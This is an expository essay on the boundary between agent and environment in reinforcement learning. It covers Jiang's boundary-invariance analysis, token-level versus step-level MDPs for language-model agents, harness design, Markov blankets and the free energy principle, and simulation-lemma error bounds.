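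We can't always tell from data whether realizability holds. If there are so many contexts that none appears twice, payments that follow a fixed list, with a 0 or 1 assigned at random to each context, look exactly like coin tosses. The constant prediction 0.5 equals Q* if the payments are coin tosses, but misses it by 0.5 in every context if they follow a list. Repeated visits to one context would distinguish the two cases, but they require a simulator that we can reset, and resetting it requires choosing a boundary around what is restored. Copying a computer's entire memory also copies its random number generator, so the same actions lead to the same outcome each time, whereas if we only replay the same screens and actions, later chance events can still differ.

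### What stays the same

Jiang gives a sufficient condition for an analysis to be boundary-invariant, meaning it gives the same result wherever we draw the boundary. The analysis's assumptions and its definition of the best achievable value may refer to states and actions only through the values of functions in F, averaged over distributions that arise from running policies. Both restrictions are necessary because dropping either would allow statements about individual states, which depend on the boundary. For example, a function outside F could equal 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else, and an artificial distribution could put all its weight on one state.

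For the bandit, Jiang replaces realizability with two weaker requirements on some function f* in F. Its average prediction must equal the average reward under every policy that the algorithm might produce. Its mean squared error must also be lower than that of any other function in F by exactly the mean squared distance between the two functions. The constant 0.5 meets both requirements. The guarantee becomes

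v ≥ v(f*) − 2√(Cε),

where v(f*) is the value of always taking the action that f* rates highest. With unlimited data this gives 0.5 under both descriptions.

The second requirement excludes functions that are right only on average. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in both contexts, and F contains one function that predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, and another that predicts 0.6 in both. The first function has the correct average, but its mean squared error is 0.25. The second function's error is only 0.01, so the algorithm picks it.

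Jiang extends the analysis to fitted Q-iteration over many steps, but acknowledges that the condition isn't fully rigorous, because a strict version would be either long-winded or too restrictive. We can test the new assumptions by averaging over data, but we would have to do this for every function in F and every relevant distribution, which is impractical for a neural network. If no function meets the requirements, we need an approximate version of the theorem, which Jiang leaves to later work. Proofs that depend on the boundary are easier, and Jiang doesn't propose giving them up.

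The algorithm's behaviour therefore stays the same when the boundary moves, and so does the average return of any fixed policy from the usual starting states, which we can estimate by running the policy. But Q*, realizability, the optimal policy and its value all depend on the boundary. "Optimal" means best among agents that can see and do certain things, as it did for the driver. At one extreme, we can draw all the random numbers an environment will need in advance and put them in its initial state. The environment is then deterministic, and the optimal agent knows the result of every coin toss beforehand.

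Demonstrations by such a well-informed agent can be useless to a learner that sees less. Suppose a game ends in room A or room B, and the player wins by pressing the button that matches the room. A learner that can't tell the rooms apart should use its earlier moves to make one room as likely as possible. An expert that sees the room wins every time, so its earlier moves can be arbitrary, and copying them doesn't help the learner. Jiang constructs a case like this to show that imitation can fail completely when expert and learner have different boundaries.

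### Tokens or whole responses

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train such models as agents that search the web, write software or shop online over many rounds. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways to describe this setting as an MDP.

In a token-level MDP, the state is all the text so far and the action is the next token. While the model is writing a response, the environment only appends each token to the text, so all the randomness is in the policy, as in the all-policy model of the robot's battery. In a step-level MDP, the action is a complete response, such as reasoning followed by a search query. The environment carries out the query and returns a new observation and a reward. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that a task with only one response then becomes a contextual bandit, as in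 Jiang's example.

Both descriptions give the same probabilities for what the model writes. The probability of a response a, made up of tokens y₁ to y_L, after an observation o is

π(a|o) = π(y₁|o) × π(y₂|o,y₁) × … × π(y_L|o,y₁,…,y_{L−1}).

A half-written response is a state of the environment in the token-level model and a stage of the agent's internal work in the step-level model.

The choice starts to matter when developers derive a training method from the MDP. A standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. The advantage of an action is how much better things went than the critic predicted, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. A token-level critic makes a prediction at every token, while a step-level critic makes one per response. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared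 the two on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The step-level version earned more reward in all five comparisons. The gains were small in WebShop (0.75 against 0.73 with one model) and larger in Sokoban (2.29 against 1.93, and 3.74 against 2.90). Li and colleagues think the token-level critic does worse because it has to handle two very different kinds of transition. Usually the text grows by one token, but between responses it grows by a whole block of output from the environment.

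The same discount factor also has a different effect at each level. A visit to WebShop takes about five responses, which can total 250 tokens. At γ = 0.99, a reward five responses away keeps 95 percent of its weight, while a reward 250 tokens away keeps 8 percent. In *CAPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured WebShop scores while varying the discount factor and the level at which they computed advantages.

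| Discount factor | Score with token-level advantages | Score with step-level advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| 0.99 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| 0.95 | 63.0 | 73.5 |

Without discounting, these two methods are almost the same, because the advantage in this set-up is the final return minus the critic's prediction, and their scores are only about one point apart. Most of the benefit of the step-level version depends on discounting per response instead of per token.

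The step-level MDP isn't clearly the correct one either, because using its exact probability ratios can lower performance. PPO limits each update using the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. For a complete response, this is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If every token becomes 1 percent more likely, a response of 140 tokens becomes about four times as likely. Wang and colleagues found that the exact product gave a WebShop score of 68.7, compared with 73.8 when each token was treated separately. Adjusting the product for the length of the response raised the score to 78.1, but the adjusted number is no longer the probability ratio of any action the agent takes.

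Even the way a program stores its data can alter what it learns. Many programs store each response as a separate row, so longer attempts at a task take up more rows. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, in which a success took 14 responses and a failure took 50. If the program averages over rows, the failure gets 78 percent of the weight instead of half. Giving each attempt equal weight, both in the average outcome and in the update, raised the success rate from 73 to 83 percent with a small model and from 74 to 81 percent with a larger one. Correcting only the average outcome lowered the small model's success rate to 38 percent. In WebShop, where failures are not much longer than successes, the full correction raised the small model's success rate from 66 to 70 percent but lowered the larger model's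 from 65 to 57 percent. Each comparison used a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be noise.

This is consistent with Jiang, whose result holds the learning program fixed. Redescribing the boundary affects training only once someone rewrites the program to match.

### Which side is the harness on?

A harness is the ordinary software between a language model and the outside world. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines it by four elements: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; context management, which decides what text the model sees; and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. *EnvHarness* (2026) uses the equation "Agent = Model + Harness", which counts the harness as part of the agent and fits the way companies sell these systems. During training, however, the harness usually belongs to the policy's environment by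 Sutton and Barto's rule, because the model's weights change while the harness stays fixed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) likewise argues that training a model for a given harness has to treat the harness boundary as fixed.

The training code often represents this boundary as a mask, a list of ones and zeros that determines which tokens the update affects. In Agent-R1, tokens that the model wrote as part of its action get a one, and prompts and tool outputs get a zero. The program also has to store the exact tokens. Cheng and colleagues warn that if it saves a conversation as text and later converts it back, the tokens may differ from the originals, and training then adjusts the probabilities of actions that the agent never took.

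A benchmark score measures a model together with a harness, and the harness has a large effect. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tested six versions of a small model on 500 programming tasks in four harnesses. On average, the models solved 2.1 percent of the tasks in the worst harness and 9.3 percent in the best. Reinforcement learning in these four harnesses added only 0.5 or 0.8 percentage points, depending on the method, and produced no significant gain in a fifth harness not used in training. Swapping harnesses does more than move the boundary, because it changes what actually happens.

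Training in one harness can also make a model dependent on that harness. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that the model often learns to solve tasks under the harness's conventions, and recommends training in several harnesses. Some of what a policy learns can still transfer. The method in *Harness-S* (2026) still outperformed other training methods in two unfamiliar harnesses, although it scored lower there than in its own harness.

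Another option is to improve the harness along with the model. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a teacher model revises the tools while the policy learns, and keeps a revision only if it helps. On three programming benchmarks, this scored 6.4 to 12.6 percentage points higher than a standard method that trains only the policy. During a task, the harness is still part of the policy's environment, because the policy can't rewrite it. The developers can change both, so they can treat the model and harness as one system to optimise.

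A file where the model keeps notes could go on either side of the boundary. We can treat its contents as the memory variable m of a POMDP policy, or as part of the environment's state, with "write to the file" as an action. Both give the same closed chain. Under the rule, the file fits better in the environment if it has a size limit or if other programs can edit it, because the agent then can't change it arbitrarily.

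Context management is harder to assign to one side of the boundary. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks something has to shorten the history. Agent-R1 assigns this to the environment, which uses a fixed rule to build each observation from the full history. Cheng and colleagues compared three such rules on school maths problems, using the same model and training algorithm. Keeping only the question and the most recent results worked better than keeping everything or having a language model summarise the history. They caution against generalising from the poor result for summaries, which came from a small model.

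In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead make the summary one of the agent's own actions. The policy writes it, and training rewards the summary's tokens according to whether the agent eventually completes the task. To test how much summaries matter, they changed the model that wrote the summaries and kept the programming model fixed. The success rate ranged from 49 to 55.5 percent, a difference of 13 tasks out of 200. Training a larger model on both programming and summarizing raised its success rate from 59.8 to 66.4 percent. This gain includes the benefit of training on programming, so it doesn't isolate the effect of moving the summary to the agent's side.

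The agent can also control when to summarise. In *AutoCompact* (2026), the harness offers a "compact" action, which the model learns to use at suitable moments. The masks follow the same boundary between agent and environment. The training method in *FOCUS* (2026) gives credit to summary tokens that the policy wrote and masks out fixed harness text.

*Remember When It Matters* (2026) assigns memory to a second agent, which watches the first and decides when to remind it of something. Each agent is then part of the other's environment. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trained a separate context manager for several models and found that it learned to manage context differently for each. The manager left an average of about 1,900 tokens of context for a DeepSeek model and 7,000 for a GLM model. The model that does the task is part of the manager's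 environment, and the best way to shorten a history depends on which model will read it.

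## When does a closed system divide exactly into two parts?

The braking driver's closed chain was already a product of three factors, so moving the boundary only regrouped them. In general, the closed chain K is given as a single table, and only some such tables split into an agent part and an environment part.

Suppose a modeller has sorted the system's variables into two groups. Each state of the whole is then a pair (x,e), where x describes the proposed agent and e describes everything else. Let o(e) be the aspect of e that can affect x, and a(x) the aspect of x that can affect e. These two functions make up the interface. The system factorises if

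K(x′,e′|x,e) = K_X(x′|x,o(e)) · K_E(e′|e,a(x)).

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, uses this form to model an agent and its environment as two coupled physical systems.

A room with a thermostat is a simple case. Let x be whether the heater is on and e be whether the room is cold, mild or hot. The heater will be on at the next step if the room is cold and off otherwise, so o(e) only has to distinguish cold from the rest. The room's next temperature depends on its present temperature, the heater and random draughts.

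The product requires two conditions. For any chain at all, the rules of probability give

K(x′,e′|x,e) = P(x′|x,e) · P(e′|x,e,x′).

The interface condition is that P(x′|x,e) is the same for all e with the same o(e), and P(e′|x,e) is the same for all x with the same a(x). The independence condition is that, given the present pair (x,e), learning x′ doesn't help us predict e′. Independence removes x′ from the last factor of P(x′|x,e)P(e′|x,e,x′), and the interface condition then turns the two factors into K_X and K_E. Conversely, if a chain factorises, summing the product over e′ leaves K_X and summing it over x′ leaves K_E, so the chain meets both conditions.

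We can find the narrowest interface by merging all states of e that give the same probabilities for x′ for every value of x, as mild and hot do for the thermostat. Every chain meets the interface condition if the interface is wide enough, since o(e) can be the whole of e. Widening the interface doesn't help a chain meet the independence condition, which involves neither o nor a.

### A coin that both parts copy

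Let x and e each be 0 or 1. At every step, both parts copy the result of the same fair coin flip. Whatever their current values, x′ and e′ are each 1 with probability one half. The interface condition therefore holds even if there is no interface. But the product of the two parts' separate probabilities is wrong, because it gives x′ and e′ a one-half chance of differing when they are always equal.

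| Next pair (x′,e′) | Actual probability | Product of the separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Fagan writes the interface condition as two conditional independence statements, followed by the product. The coin example shows that the product also requires the next states of agent and environment to be independent given the present pair of states. Fagan includes this assumption when explaining the product.

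Power cuts can be a source of randomness shared by the robot and its environment. Suppose the recycling robot's office loses power at random on one step in ten, and each cut both wipes the robot's memory and stops the charger. A model that multiplies the two separate probabilities predicts that a robot whose memory has just been wiped will find the charger working nine times out of ten, when in fact it never will.

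One remedy is to add the coin to the state. If e includes a variable for whether a cut is about to happen, and o(e) reveals it, then both parts respond to something in the present pair, and their next states are independent given that pair. The drawback is that this adds a variable and widens the interface.

Another remedy is to use shorter time steps, which even an ordinary MDP can require. Suppose the coin-tossing robot remembers its last action. From a low battery, the chance that at the next step it remembers recharging and has a high battery is 0.5, because recharging always works. If the memory and the battery were independent, the chance would be 0.35, the product of the separate probabilities 0.5 and 0.7. They are dependent because the robot's choice both enters the memory and affects the battery within one step. If we split the step, the robot first chooses an action and stores it,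 and the battery then responds to the stored action. Independence holds because only one part changes in each half-step.

In a deterministic world, every pair has one successor, so the independence condition always holds. Fagan assumes that the microscopic world is deterministic and attributes the randomness in the agent's behaviour to details of the environment that the interface leaves out. On this view, a shared coin is a detail that affects both parts but that the coarse-graining has discarded. Independence, like closure, is therefore a property of the summary variables, and choosing different ones may restore it.

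### From coupled machines to an MDP

Two machines that satisfy the product are almost a policy and a POMDP, but the timing differs. The environment's next state depends on a(x), an action that the agent set before it could react to o(e). We can account for this delay by including the pending action in the environment's state, which becomes the pair (e,a(x)). The observation is o(e), the agent's memory is x, and K_X is a policy with memory. The environment's dynamics are K_E plus the rule that each new action replaces the pending one. Multiplying the two parts gives back the original chain, so the translation is exact.

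A few more ingredients turn this into an MDP with a policy π(a|s).

| Ingredient | What it requires | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary dynamics | K_E is the same at every step | Add the cause of the change, such as the time of day, to e |
| Reward | The modeller assigns a number to each transition | The model predicts behaviour but doesn't rank policies |
| Fully revealing observation | o(e) is different for every e | The environment is a POMDP |
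| Memoryless policy | K_X depends on x only through the pending action | The agent's memory is part of the closed chain's state |

An agent with memory can act in an MDP, but a table of π(a|s) doesn't describe it fully. Neither the two coin-copying bits nor the thermostat has a reward, because nothing in a closed chain specifies which of its states are good.

### An automaton in a world of cells

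Physical things directly affect only what is near them, which suggests that an object's edge could serve as its interface. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, prove a result of this kind for worlds made of cells that all follow the same local rule.

Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. To predict a cell's next state, we need to know the current states of that cell and its eight neighbours. To predict its state after two steps, we also need the states of the neighbours' neighbours, for a total of 24 other cells. For k steps, we need the states of (2k + 1)² − 1 other cells.

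The k-step boundary of a set of cells consists of the cells we need to know, besides the set itself, to predict the set's contents k steps later. An embedded automaton has input cells, output cells and memory cells, all of them ordinary cells of the world. Its next output and memory depend only on its input and present memory. Lewandowski and colleagues show that if the k-step boundary of the memory cells is the set of input cells, the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory acting on a POMDP.

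The proof uses the definition of the boundary, which makes the memory's contents after k steps depend only on its present contents and those of the input cells. The world's own rule therefore carries out the memory update. The input cells' contents are the observation, and the output cells' contents are the action. The state of the whole world has the Markov property, but the automaton observes only part of that state.

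This gives an exact boundary, but often a very wide one. If the memory is a block of 10 by 10 cells, the boundary contains 44 cells outside the block for one step, 96 for two steps and 800 for ten. Lewandowski and colleagues note that the world may need several steps to carry out one step of the automaton. If it needs ten, the automaton's observation would be eight times the size of its memory.

The theorem also covers only one direction of the interface condition. It ensures that the world affects the memory only through the input cells, but the product requires that the automaton affect the rest of the world only through its output cells. In the Game of Life, the states of cells just outside the block can depend on the block's outer k layers k steps earlier. For k = 1, the 36 cells around the edge of the block have to count as output, leaving 64 private ones. For k = 5, all 100 cells are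 output and the automaton has no private memory.

The theorem avoids this problem by letting the POMDP's state be the whole world, including the automaton. In an ordinary MDP we can change the policy without changing the environment, but here changing the policy means rewriting cells in the environment's state. The independence condition holds automatically because Lewandowski and colleagues consider only deterministic worlds.

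Being part of the world has implications for learning. A block of 100 two-state cells has at most 2¹⁰⁰ different contents, whereas the number of possible contents of the whole grid is unlimited. However large a finite automaton is, there are sequences of behaviour that it can't produce.

### Markov blankets

So far the modeller has chosen which variables belong to x. One research programme hopes to find the boundary from the system's statistics instead, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's idea of a Markov blanket. The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables whose values make all the rest irrelevant to predicting it. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects, the blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

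*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in the house, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. The surge is included because, if the alarm has gone off, learning of a surge makes movement less likely. A neighbour who phones when the alarm rings is outside the blanket, because once we know whether the alarm went off, we learn nothing more about movement from the call.

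The neuroscientist Karl Friston applied the idea to living things as part of the free energy principle, a theory on which organisms act and perceive so as to keep their sensations predictable. Friston divides a system into internal states μ, external states η and blanket states b between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, which work in the other direction. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) defines the boundary between a system and its environment by the condition

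p(μ,η|b) = p(μ|b) · p(η|b).

The blanket condition looks like the factorised chain, but it concerns the states at one moment, while the chain concerns the step from one moment to the next. Suppose a box contains a red or a blue ball with equal probability. A robot looks inside and remembers the colour, and then the lid closes. The robot and the box factorise exactly, because the robot responds only to what it sees and the ball responds to nothing. But after the lid has closed, the robot's memory still matches the ball, although the interface shows only a closed lid. If the two were independent given what the interface shows, they would match only half the time. Any agent that remembers something useful about a hidden part of the world violates the blanket condition in this way.

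Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, prove that neither kind of condition implies the other. Their examples have one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable, with linear influences and random noise. In the first, the internal and external variables don't directly influence each other, but their long-run correlation is still about 0.15 after controlling for the other two variables. In the second, they do directly influence each other, but this correlation is zero because the effects cancel.

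Some later work on the free energy principle assumes a further restriction on the dynamics. Biehl and colleagues show that this restriction and the original structure together put the four variables in a line: external, sensory, active, internal. The sensory variable then has no direct effect on the internal one, so they question whether "sensory" is still the right word.

In a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' article, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl point out that we can recover independence by using the whole history of the interface. The factorised chain shows why. If x and e start out independent, the probability of their two histories is

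[p(x₀) · Πₜ K_X(xₜ₊₁|xₜ,oₜ)] · [p(e₀) · Πₜ K_E(eₜ₊₁|eₜ,aₜ)],

where oₜ and aₜ are the observation and action at step t. Once we fix the record of observations and actions, the first bracket depends only on the agent's history and the second only on the environment's. The two histories are therefore independent given the record. In the example of the box, the record includes the colour that the robot saw, which accounts for the match.

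Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accept some of Biehl and colleagues' points but deny that any of them undermines the theory. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) defines the blanket over whole histories (paths) instead of momentary states. In the simplest dynamics it gives that guarantee such a blanket, the random fluctuations inside, outside and on the boundary are independent of one another. This rules out a shared source of randomness, such as a shared coin, so this version of the blanket is close to the factorised chain.

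### Is a blanket a boundary in the world?

Even a mathematically sound Markov blanket is a feature of a model. Bruineberg and colleagues call it a "Pearl blanket" when it is used as a tool for inference, and a "Friston blanket" when it is meant to be the real boundary of an organism or a mind. They argue that researchers have often moved from the first to the second without justifying the step.

Much of the literature relies on Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup", in which particles attract and repel one another and settle into a blob. Friston picked the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states, a largely arbitrary number, and worked out which others formed their blanket. The result looks like a cell with a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the forces are short-range and the particles are densely packed. They also object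 that the analysis counted the electrochemical influences between particles but not the Newtonian forces, and that a different threshold for what counts as a connection would have given a different network.

Their other main example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spine can make the leg kick because a doctor's hammer has struck the tendon or because the patient's brain has sent a command. The hammer and the command can both cause the same effect, so the hammer is in the command's Markov blanket. In Friston's scheme, the hammer would be one of the patient's sensory states.

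This is a problem if the blanket is part of the organism, as in *Metacognitive particles*, which defines an object as its internal states plus its blanket. It is less of a problem for the factorised chain, where the hammer's blow is the observation o(e), an aspect of the environment that affects the patient's next state. An interface can consist of variables from both sides while each variable still belongs to its own side.

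The example raises a second difficulty that does carry over. If we add the tendon and the sensory nerve to the model, the hammer no longer directly causes the neurons to fire, and the blanket moves inwards. With more detail, it could end up at the chemicals in the nearest synapse. The blanket we find depends on which variables we include, and we choose those according to our data and our question. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that someone who takes blankets to be real boundaries needs a separate argument for privileging one model.

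Commentators disagreed about how far to take this criticism. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further, arguing that even if we accepted Friston blankets, they wouldn't do what their proponents want. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, challenge the criticism from a realist position. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum between the two kinds of blanket. A model can represent a real boundary more or less well, and we can improve it by adding features of that boundary, such as how a cell produces its own membrane.

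*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) stresses the difference between observing and intervening. A thinker has to represent its own boundary as well as the world to work out what its actions cause, so the commentary places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". The three models of the recycling robot's battery support this emphasis on intervention, because only a change of program could distinguish them.

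The idea of a continuum fits MDPs well, since experiments can rule out a proposed division but may leave several others standing.

### Boundaries that move

A glider is a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. If we draw a box of 3 by 3 cells around it, the glider will have left the box completely twelve steps later. The box still has an exact boundary in Lewandowski and colleagues' sense, as does every finite set of cells, whatever it contains. But this boundary belongs to a fixed region of the grid rather than to the glider.

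We could let the box travel with the glider. The contents of the shifted box after four steps depend on a square of 11 by 11 cells, and if everything in that square except the glider is dead, the glider reappears intact. The recycling robot's MDP similarly uses variables, such as "the robot's battery", that travel with the robot. This works as long as we can tell which object is the robot. If two gliders collide and one emerges, the travelling box doesn't determine whether it is the first glider, the second or a new one.

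*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) identifies this as a general weakness of methods that pick out structures at each moment and then try to match them over time. Friston's blankets, at least in their 2013 form, have this weakness too. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that many criticisms of blankets apply only to static ones. It develops a method for finding blankets that change over time, intended for things like flames and organisms, which move and exchange matter with their surroundings.

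A moving blanket still doesn't explain how the boundary forms. In another commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono point out that a living cell's metabolism builds the membrane separating it from its surroundings. Friston's theory requires the blanket to exist before the organism can act, but a real organism keeps making its boundary by acting.

Biehl proposes identifying an agent with a spatiotemporal pattern rather than a set of variables. Such a pattern specifies the values of particular variables at particular times, such as "these five cells are alive now, those five at the next step". Patterns meet three requirements that a fixed set of variables doesn't: they can have parts in both space and time, occupy different variables at different times, and differ from one possible history to another. The last requirement matters because a glider that survives in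 one history may hit something and disappear in another.

Since most patterns are arbitrary collections of cells, Biehl needs a way to select the ones that hang together. The idea is that every part of a genuine entity makes the other parts more probable. For a given way of cutting a pattern into parts, its specific local integration is

log₂ [p(whole pattern) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …)].

A pattern's complete local integration is the lowest value across all ways of cutting it. If that value is above zero, the pattern counts as an entity.

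One of Biehl's test systems has two independent bits, each of which keeps its initial value forever. Suppose both start at random. The pattern "the first bit is 1 now and 1 at the next step" has probability 1/2, and so does each of its halves, so its integration is log₂[(1/2)/(1/4)] = 1 bit. The pattern "both bits are 1 now" has probability 1/4, which is the product of its halves' probabilities, so its integration is zero. The history of a single bit is therefore an entity, while the two bits together are not.

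The definition handles movement without any matching between time steps, because a pattern already includes all its times. But it is hard to apply, since a pattern of only 20 cell values has about 52 trillion possible partitions. Biehl calculates the entities only for very small systems and says that large ones would need substantial approximations. The definition is also too broad to define agents, since soap bubbles have integrated parts too.

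## How much error does an inexact division cause?

A closed system factorises into agent and environment only if the two affect each other through the interface alone, and no real machine meets this condition exactly. A robot's processor warms the room, uses charge and takes time to compute each action. If the robot's program shares a computer with other programs, its memory use can slow them down. These side effects vary with the program the robot runs, so the next state depends slightly on that program as well as on the present state and the listed action. How much this matters depends mostly on how far ahead we want to predict and on whether the system recovers from the side effects.

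We can measure the size of such a leak by total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. In the recycling robot's model, a search that starts with the battery high leaves it high with probability 0.9. If a program that draws extra power lowers this to 0.89, the distance is 0.01.

### A bound on the error

Suppose the true next-state distribution Q is always within total variation distance ε of the model's P(s′|s,a), though Q may also depend on the program's internals or on the past. The policy depends only on the present state s. Rewards depend only on the present state and action, and lie between 0 and R_max. Let v be the return the model predicts, w the true expected return, and D the largest gap between them in any situation.

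The immediate reward is the same in the model and in reality, so it cancels. For a given state and action, the remaining difference between w and v is

γ [Σ Q(s′)w(s′) − Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′)],

where both sums run over next states s′. If we subtract and add Σ Q(s′)v(s′), the bracket becomes

Σ Q(s′)[w(s′) − v(s′)] + Σ [Q(s′) − P(s′|s,a)]v(s′).

The left-hand sum is an average of gaps one step later, so its size is at most D. The right-hand sum is the effect of using the wrong probabilities once. Since v lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), moving a probability of ε from the best state to the worst changes the average of v by at most εR_max/(1 − γ). Together these give

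D ≤ γD + γεR_max/(1 − γ),

and solving for D gives

D ≤ γεR_max/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much future return a single wrong transition can affect. The other arises because a new error can occur at every step.

This result is a version of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced to analyse how a learner should explore. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a similar proof for rewards between 0 and 1. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the gap as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the path that the policy actually takes, so errors in states that the policy rarely visits add little to it.

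### The same leak over short and long horizons

With ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the bound is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 and the highest possible return is 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the model predicts that this will continue forever. In reality, the robot's processor has a 0.01 chance at each step of overheating and destroying the robot, ending all later rewards. The true expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99γ), but the model predicts 1/(1 − γ).

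| Discount factor | Return without the leak | Bound on the error | Actual cost of the leak | Share of return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 91% |

Lobel and Parr use this kind of example to prove that their improved bound is the best possible. No leak with the same ε and the same range of rewards can cause more error than this one. The older bound is too high because it adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, which comes to 200 percent after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions overlap, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. At most 87 percent of the probability can therefore be in the wrong place after 200 steps.

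The robot lasts about 100 steps on average, and its return depends mainly on the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. When γ = 0.9, that is 10 steps and the leak hardly matters, but when γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps and the leak halves the return. A division between robot and office that is good for planning the next few minutes can therefore be bad for planning the month.

A long horizon makes a leak dangerous only if the leak's effects last. Suppose the recycling robot earns 1 for each search and nothing for recharging, and always recharges when its battery is low. If its program lowers the chance of a high battery staying high from 0.9 to 0.89, ε is again 0.01. The return from a high battery falls from 91.0 to 90.2 at γ = 0.99, and the loss is less than 1 percent both there and at γ = 0.9. The loss is small because a robot with a drained battery misses only one step of searching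 while it recharges, and then has a high battery again.

A modeller who knows about a leak can often include it in the model. Lobel and Parr point out that a constant chance of losing all future reward acts like a lower discount factor. The overheating robot with γ = 0.99 has the same value as a safe robot with γ = 0.9801, so its effective horizon is about 50 steps instead of 100.

The bound also limits how much we lose by planning with the wrong model. If we find the best policy for the model and use it in reality, we lose at most twice the largest error in evaluating any single policy. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1.65 out of 10. This guarantee requires the leak to stay below ε for every policy we compare, including the one that is best in reality.

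### When the world doesn't wait

The derivation assumes a fixed policy, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy. Suppose its action probabilities drift by up to δ, again in total variation distance. The same argument, with an extra term for the changed rewards, shows that the error in the predicted return is at most δR_max/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, a drift of 0.01 makes this limit useless. A prediction of return is therefore safest when the policy changes little over the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps it covers. Many training programs keep the policy fixed while they collect a batch of experience, then update it.

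The environment also has to stay the same, or nearly the same, while the agent computes. A chessboard does, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves three metres if the agent takes a tenth of a second to choose an action. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, warn that people often use MDPs as if the state stood still while the agent selects an action.

If selecting an action always takes exactly one time step, the modeller can remove the error entirely by adding the pending action to the state, the same method that turns two coupled machines into a POMDP. Ramstedt and Pal prove that a policy taking turns with this enlarged environment produces the same process as a policy acting on the original environment in real time. However, enlarging the environment can make learning harder. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, did worse in the enlarged environments.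 Ramstedt and Pal think this is because it had to learn from data how a pending action takes effect. Their own algorithm, which uses this known structure, did better.

A delay that depends on the program is a more serious problem. If two programs have the same π but one takes four steps to decide and the other takes one, they are not interchangeable, because the world changes while they compute and they encounter different states. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish et al., 2026) therefore treats the agent as a procedure that runs in time rather than a function of the state.

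They then let the agent choose how long to think. In real-time Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, a small network selects whether the agent plans for one, two, three or four frames. A fast reflex policy supplies the moves until the plan is ready, and the planner takes those moves into account. Each choice of thinking time then works like an action that lasts several frames. This makes thinking time part of the interface, so it is no longer a leak. The agent did better than agents with a fixed amount of planning across these games and timed versions of Hex and Go.

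Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, separate two problems caused by slow decisions. The first is inaction. If a decision takes four steps, a single copy of the agent controls only one step in four, and something else, such as standing still, has to fill the other three. Running four copies, each starting one step after the last, solves this because an action is then ready at every step. The second problem, delay, remains because each action is still based on a state from four steps ago.

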